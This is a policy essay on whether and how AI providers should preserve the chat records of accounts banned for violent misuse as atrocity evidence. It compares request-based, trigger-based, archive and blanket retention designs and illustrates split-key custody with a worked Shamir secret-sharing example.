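Legislators can do the most about legal demands and reverse warrants, because courts and companies usually follow the law. Rules protect much less against a foreign intelligence service that steals data or a new regime that repeals the safeguards. Dividing the encryption keys among institutions in several countries would make it harder for either to read the records, but once readable records exist, no rule can guarantee that only authorized people will have them.

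A provider can completely protect its users' data from governments only by not keeping it. CyberInsider reports that Proton VPN, a Swiss service that hides users' internet addresses, has received 458 binding orders since 2017 and identified nobody, because it does not keep the necessary logs. An AI provider that also kept no such logs would protect the media officer as well as every dissident.

A duty to preserve records becomes more dangerous as it covers more types of accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans after appeals (Anthropic, 2026). The company can ban people not only for harmful conduct but also for using its products from countries where it does not offer them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a rule that covered every banned account could preserve the chats of a Chinese dissident whose only violation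 was using Claude in China.

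## Designs for a preservation duty compared

Before deciding how many accounts a preservation duty should cover, lawmakers need a reason to impose the duty on a company that did not commit the crime.

The usual starting point is the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. A company should check whether its business may harm people and help repair any harm it caused or contributed to. If its product is merely linked to the harm, it should use its influence to reduce the harm but need not provide a remedy itself.

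The Principles do not mention preserving evidence of other people's crimes. Al Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, says that preserving social media posts and sharing them with the authorities arguably falls within the Principles. The essay relies partly on the claim that companies must "protect" human rights, a duty that the Principles assign to states. The provisions on remedy are a firmer basis for preservation, because victims can rarely get a remedy without evidence. A chatbot that drafted the media officer's script also comes closer to contributing to the harm than a platform that hosted a recording of the script.

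This reasoning has an odd result if the chatbot refused every request and the company promptly banned the officer. The company then contributed nothing, yet its record of the requests would be just as useful to a court. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, relies on the commentary to Principle 12 and holds that companies' responsibilities increase during armed conflict. That is a good argument for companies to act voluntarily, but only legislation can bind those that refuse.

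### The law of complicity

Criminal law forbids companies' staff to help with atrocities but does not require them to keep records. The Rome Statute's rule on assistance covers only people who act with the purpose of facilitating a crime, and Wilmshurst and colleagues expect that the heads of digital services will often lack that purpose. They make an exception for a provider that an authoritarian leader develops to carry out the regime's criminal policies.

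Other rules require less. Someone who intentionally contributes to a group's crimes can be guilty if they know what the group intends. A civilian superior who consciously disregards information about subordinates' crimes can be responsible for them, though a chatbot's user is not the company's subordinate. National courts can sometimes try the company itself. In a 2021 case over the cement maker Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court held that a company that knows about crimes against humanity can be complicit in them without sharing the perpetrators' aims. International law is much less settled on whether companies are also responsible when a state misuses data they host, the question Katsoni raises about Microsoft.

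The provider's knowledge therefore matters, and the misuse record is often the best evidence of it. A company that kept serving the armed group after a reviewer understood its plans would face much greater legal risk than one that banned the officer.

### When the log incriminates the provider

Suppose the log shows that the safety system flagged six conversations before anyone looked at them, and that the chatbot suggested naming a village. The log would help prosecutors convict the media officer, and it would also help victims' families sue the provider, whose employees decide whether to keep the log.

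Meta has faced a similar conflict over Myanmar, where it held evidence against the army while survivors were making claims against Meta itself. Amnesty International (2025) reports that Meta refused a request from Rohingya communities to fund a $1 million education project in the refugee camps. In January 2025 a survivor, Maung Sawyeddollah, filed a whistleblower complaint about Meta with the US securities regulator. These events show why a company's goodwill is a poor basis for preserving evidence, though they do not suggest that Meta destroyed any.

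Ordinary litigation law helps a little. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to it. But a provider that bans an account and hears nothing for 30 days may have no reason to expect a lawsuit. The ICC prosecutor's policy also accepts routine data minimization, according to CircleID, so a company that wants to avoid holding embarrassing evidence can quite safely set a short deletion schedule.

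A preservation duty can reduce this conflict by leaving the provider no choice about what to save. If the provider must seal the whole account on the day of the ban and deposit a hash of it with an outside body, it cannot later keep the model's refusals and delete its answers without being detected.

The duty also gives companies a reason to mislabel violent misuse, since a company could avoid the duty by closing the account for spam instead. A regulator could check samples of closed accounts for this. Lawmakers could also specify that banning a user or preserving a record is not in itself evidence of the company's guilt, while keeping the record's contents available to courts.

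### Should companies store evidence at all?

Some of the people who most want this evidence saved think someone other than the companies should keep it. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*, which describes a joint project with the International Bar Association and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, holds that technology companies "should not, nor do they want to be," the custodians of this evidence. In Thompson's *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*, a 2022 interview, the Berkeley center's Alexa Koenig agreed that the task does not fit the companies' mission or incentives.

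Privacy advocates worry that companies will end up storing data for the police. This is a strong argument against blanket retention, but a much weaker one against a rule that stops a provider from deleting records it already has on one banned account.

Koenig said that some ICC judges would like evidence to come directly from the company, with its metadata intact and a clear chain of custody from the uploader to the court. An intermediary would add another link to that chain.

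### The five designs side by side

Almost all the published proposals concern social media, not AI. Human Rights Watch, the Berkeley center, the Oversight Board and the legal organization TRIAL International wrote about posts that platforms remove. Wilmshurst and her co-authors, in their 2026 paper for the think tank Chatham House, discuss technology companies in general and do not single out chatbot logs. Applying any of them to private chats is therefore an inference.

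The table gives each design a specific form so that they can be compared. The periods are illustrative.

| | No duty | On request | After a trigger | Independent archive | Blanket retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Company's choice | Request from a court, police force or UN mechanism | Ban for violent misuse after human review | The same ban, then a transfer | Any use of the service |
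| Data covered | Company's choice | Accounts in the request | Whole account for a period around the violation | The same | Everyone's chats and account data |
| Duration | Company policy | 90 days, renewable | 5 years, or 20 in a declared atrocity situation | Up to 30 years, with regular reviews | 2 years |
| Holder | Provider | Provider | Provider | Archive | Provider |
| Who authorizes access | Company, within existing law | A judge | A judge | A judge and the archive | A judge |
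| Notice to the user | Company policy | When it is safe | With the ban, and after any disclosure | The same | In the terms of service |
| Deletion | Company's schedule | When the request expires | Automatic, or earlier after a successful appeal | After a review or a successful appeal | Automatic |
| Penalty | None | Fine or contempt of court | Fine for early deletion | Fine for failing to transfer | Fine for early deletion |

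To compare the results, suppose the provider bans the media officer on March 1, 2027, and the killings follow in April. The UN creates an investigative mechanism in mid-2028. In 2030 a defector tells it which chatbot the press office used, and in 2031 German police arrest the officer.

### No duty

Without a duty to preserve records, whether they survive depends on the company's foresight. In 2023, in a case about a video of Armenian prisoners of war, the Oversight Board asked Meta to adopt a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities. The Board wanted the protocol to set out when preservation begins and ends, how Meta handles requests, and when it shares data with courts.

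In *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), Meta agreed in part, committing to a consistent approach to retaining such evidence and saying it was finalizing a way to keep some of it longer than usual. But it offered the board only a confidential briefing and said it would look for opportunities to tell the public more. Survivors cannot find out whether a confidential protocol covers their conflict, even if it works well. TRIAL International's *How Meta should approach preserving content depicting potential war crimes* recommends publishing the criteria for identifying, removing and archiving such content.

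In the hypothetical case, the provider deletes the officer's chats by March 31, 2027. Even a provider that kept flagged chats for two years would have deleted them before the defector spoke. The German court gets whatever is on the officer's phone, and perhaps a classifier score if the provider keeps scores longer than chats. The advantage is that the provider holds no archive of other people's chats that anyone could steal or demand.

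### Preservation on request

A duty to preserve records on request affects few people and requires someone outside the company to give a reason. It works well when an investigator learns of the account quickly. A European police officer told Human Rights Watch that if anyone saw a post before it was removed, there are almost always references to it online, so the officer knows what to ask for. A private chat leaves no such trace, so an investigator may not know to ask for it.

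The *Foreign Affairs* essay proposes letting human rights groups and international organizations ask providers to preserve records until a court can act, because neither the ICC nor the UN's mechanisms have clear authority to require it. This would let more groups make requests, but it would not help them find the account. Someone posing as a human rights group could also have an opponent's chats preserved, so the provider would have to check who was asking and why.

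A UN mechanism could request a category of accounts, such as every account banned for violent misuse with apparent links to one country, without having to identify the account. In the officer's case, though, the mechanism does not exist until more than a year after the provider deletes the chats. Short holds are another weakness. In Just Security's *Meta’s Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability*, Koenig warned that companies' usual 90-day holds are too short for war crimes cases, which can take decades.

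The officer's record therefore survives only if somebody makes a preservation request by the end of March 2027 and keeps renewing it. A German judge can then order the record's release. The court receives the chats that existed when the request arrived, and few other users are exposed.

### Preservation after a trigger

Trigger-based preservation does not require anyone outside the company to know about the account. Wilmshurst and colleagues come closest to recommending it. Where there is a serious risk of international crimes, they want companies to preserve material they take down on their own initiative, and write that "retention should be the default." They do not specify a retention period or a penalty.

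The duty to preserve records should begin when a provider bans an account for violent misuse after human review. It should cover the whole account for some months before and after the violation, so that the defense can also use the records. Because the law would be public, the ban notice could tell users that their records are being kept without revealing any particular investigation, and wrongly banned people could appeal.

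A five-year preservation period is long enough for the German arrest in 2031, but not for many atrocity cases. A declared atrocity situation could extend the period. Koenig has similarly suggested that social media companies hold graphic content from a particular place and time for longer.

The difficulty is deciding who declares the situation. Companies already make such decisions for content moderation. Meta (2026) reports that it had monitored the conflict in eastern Congo since it resumed in late 2021, and designated it a crisis in 2025 after local partners warned of escalating violence. A company can act sooner than the UN, but it may hesitate to offend a government in a large market. A law could accept a declaration from any of several bodies, such as a UN inquiry, the ICC prosecutor or a national court, so that no single body could block it.

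It is also harder to establish where a chat was written than where a video of a recognizable street was filmed. The officer might use a VPN or write the scripts from abroad. If the provider saved every chat from the region, it would mostly collect the conversations of people trying to survive the violence. A declaration should therefore lengthen the hold only on accounts already banned for violent misuse.

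Under this design, the provider keeps the officer's record until 2032, or until 2047 after a declaration. The German court can get the prompts, outputs and login history through a judge's order. The design exposes the people on the officer's list to some risk, along with colleagues who shared the account and users whom reviewers banned by mistake. If the safety system never detected the officer, the record is lost.

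### An independent archive

Transferring the record to an archive addresses the provider's conflict of interest and protects the evidence if the company goes bankrupt. The most detailed proposal, made by Human Rights Watch in 2020, was for a nongovernmental body that worked like a restricted-access research library, in a country where it could operate without government interference. Its staff would decide who could see what. The proposal also included regular audits, notice to affected people and a way to appeal.

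Human Rights Watch modeled its proposed archive on the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which may legally keep child abuse material indefinitely and alerts police to it. But it did not want the archive to alert police automatically or to have a statutory link to any government. It reported concerns from a child protection worker that the center had sometimes wrongly notified police about legal content. A similar mistake about incitement could send police to the home of a historian or a dissident.

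*Digital Lockers*, a report by the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, compares five types of archive. The *Foreign Affairs* essay also promotes evidence lockers, and explains that existing ones differ in who holds the material, who submits it, whether the law requires companies to preserve it, and who has access. Koenig said advocates had once wanted a single archive open to everyone, but realized this could get people killed. She now favors separate archives for public history, legal evidence and social science. She suggested funding them through a permanent endowment from social media companies and governments.

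White's *Closing cases with open-source* proposes a standing investigative mechanism, which could also hold such evidence permanently. A standing body would be ready on the day the officer is banned, unlike a mechanism that the UN creates a year after the killings. The Oxford project planned to study whether an international body could compel companies to provide content.

Human Rights Watch wanted journalists and academics to have access to the archive, which makes sense for posts that were once public. Private chats with an AI should be available only for legal proceedings, at least while the people in them are alive. The case for openness may grow stronger with time. In 2005, Guatemala decided to open its old police archive, including the names of people arrested between 1881 and 1997, so that the country could learn how the state had repressed them.

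American law is another obstacle. Twitter told Human Rights Watch that the Stored Communications Act prevented it from giving copies of removed posts to an archive. If the Act covers chatbots, it allows a provider to preserve the officer's chats, but the provider would probably need a new exception to transfer them. In 2023, Koenig thought an international evidence locker was likely still years away.

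If the archive existed, the officer's record would survive until at least 2031, whatever happened to the provider. Once a judge approved, the archive would release it to the German court with a custody record that included the transfer. But this design's greatest danger is that it concentrates the evidence, so one theft could expose banned users of every participating company.

### Blanket retention

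Blanket retention preserves every conversation, whether or not a safety system flags it. It could save the chats of an accomplice who wrote only in coded language, or a conversation that proves the officer's innocence. It is also the simplest rule to enforce, since the company does not have to decide what to keep.

Yet a two-year rule would fail in the officer's case. The provider would delete everything from early 2027 by early 2029, before the defector spoke. To save the record until the arrest, the provider would have to keep every user's chats for at least four years, and for decades in some atrocity cases. EU law would probably forbid even four years. Saving a few records that the trigger would have missed does not justify exposing hundreds of millions of people to leaks and to searches by future governments.

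### Splitting the key

Trigger-based preservation leaves the record with a company that may want to lose it, and an archive creates a target for spies. Split-key custody reduces both problems. The provider encrypts the record and divides the key among several institutions, so that none of them can read it alone. For the media officer's account it would work like this:

1. On the day of the ban, the provider exports the account, calculates the hash and deposits the hash with an outside service.
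2. It encrypts the export with a new random key that it uses for no other account.
3. Software divides the key into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it.
4. The provider sends a share to each of four other institutions, keeps the fifth, and destroys the whole key and its readable copies.
5. The provider and an archive each keep a copy of the encrypted file.
6. When a court wants the record, each institution checks the judge's order for itself. If at least three agree, they send their shares to the court, which reconstructs the key, opens the file and checks the hash.

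The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for step 3 in 1979. Real keys are enormous numbers, but a small one shows how it works. Let the key be 42. The software picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x² (mod 101)

Here "mod 101" means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The first institution receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on.

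| Number | Institution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider | 52 |
| 2 | A court in Ireland | 68 |
| 3 | An evidence archive in Switzerland | 90 |
| 4 | A privacy regulator in Canada | 17 |
| 5 | A university in Chile | 51 |

Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type, so any three shares reveal the key. For the first three institutions the calculation is

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

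Now suppose the provider and the Irish court try to recover the key without the archive. They can work out that 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 is −48, so the key is −48 plus the archive's share (mod 101). But that share could be any whole number from 0 to 100, so every possible key is still equally likely, however much computing power they have.

### How the three-of-five system can fail

Institutions can lose their shares or give them to the wrong people. Suppose that over 20 years each institution has a 10 percent chance of losing its share and a 10 percent chance of being hacked, bribed or coerced, and that these events are independent. The risks then depend on how many shares the system requires.

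| Shares required | Chance that nobody can open the record | Chance that an outsider can get the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring three shares balances the two risks, but requiring all of them is dangerous even for experts. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because unlocking the results required key shares from all three trustees, and one had lost his.

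The events would not be independent. If all five institutions used the same software, one flaw could expose every share. If three of them were in the same country, its government could order them to cooperate. So no country should have more than two of the institutions, and close allies may need to count as one country. American sanctions could stop the provider and any other American institution from helping the ICC, so the remaining institutions must be able to open the file without them.

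The provider could also cheat by keeping a readable copy or the whole key, and nobody could prove that it hadn't. Auditors can check its systems, but the method protects users much less from a dishonest provider than from a thief. It protects the evidence better, because the provider can't destroy the archive's copy.

An institution might send a false share to sabotage a case. The reconstructed key would then not open the file, and the court might not know whom to blame. More advanced versions of the method let everyone check each share. Three institutions could also refuse to cooperate for political reasons, so any that refuse should have to give their reasons to a court. The defense should be able to apply to open the file on the same terms as the prosecution.

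Nobody can search an encrypted file for a phrase from a broadcast, so the UN mechanism needs another way to find the officer's account. The provider could keep a short index with the date of each ban, the type of violation and the apparent country. The index would need protection, like any list of preserved accounts.

When the hold expires, at least three institutions must destroy their shares. At most two shares then remain, which is too few to rebuild the key, provided that nobody has kept a copy. If the German court has already opened the file, the court's copy is subject to separate rules.

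### A military customer with zero data retention

Suppose the broadcasts come from an army that uses the same model under a contract with zero data retention. No prompts remain after processing, so none can be preserved on request or transferred to an archive. Even a ban would leave only account and billing data to preserve, unless the contract lets the provider keep flagged content. A blanket rule would work only if it prohibited zero retention, and that prohibition would also affect hospitals and banks.

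A narrower law could require armed forces and police to keep their own sealed logs of hosted AI systems and deposit the hashes abroad. They could still refuse to hand over the logs, but they couldn't secretly rewrite them. If the case reached the ICJ, the Court could take formal note of the refusal, and its judges might draw conclusions from it. Few governments would pass such a law for their own armies, so it may be more realistic to put the requirement in the provider's contract.

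Bechrakis argues in *Code of War* that contracts between governments and AI companies increasingly regulate warfare. She describes how Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, but a federal judge blocked that designation in March 2026. OpenAI accepted defense work under different terms and has revised its limits several times. The dispute did not concern logs, but it suggests that a provider can insist on conditions and that a powerful customer can punish it for doing so. An army could also switch to a less demanding company or run a downloadable model itself.

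At a minimum, a provider that cuts off a military customer over suspected atrocities should have to preserve its billing records, administrative logs, contracts and internal review. As in Microsoft's case, these records would not reveal the customer's content, but investigators could compare the dates of use with the dates of the attacks.

### A perpetrator state where the provider has staff

In a second variation, the media officer works for the government and the provider has 40 employees in the capital. After the ban, police visit the office and demand that the provider delete the account or hand it over.

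Without a preservation duty, deleting the records is the easiest way for a company to protect its staff. A duty to preserve on request helps only if someone has already made a request. Trigger-based preservation makes deletion illegal in the provider's home country, which gives the company a reason to refuse, though the police may not accept it. It would also be harsh to fine a manager for deleting a file early to free a colleague from prison. The law should excuse people who act under such a threat and make the threat less useful.

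An independent archive keeps a copy of the records that the company cannot delete. If the decryption key is also split between the company and other institutions, the company cannot open the file alone, so detaining an employee won't produce the chats. The police might still detain one to make the company put pressure on the other institutions, so those institutions should refuse any request the company makes under duress.

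If the provider notifies the officer before securing the record, the government can act first. The provider should therefore seal the account, distribute the shares and warn its local staff before it announces the ban. Wilmshurst and colleagues want companies to examine human rights risks more carefully in conflict areas and to give employees a way to report possible complicity in international crimes. An AI provider's examination of these risks should include how quickly its local staff could leave the country.
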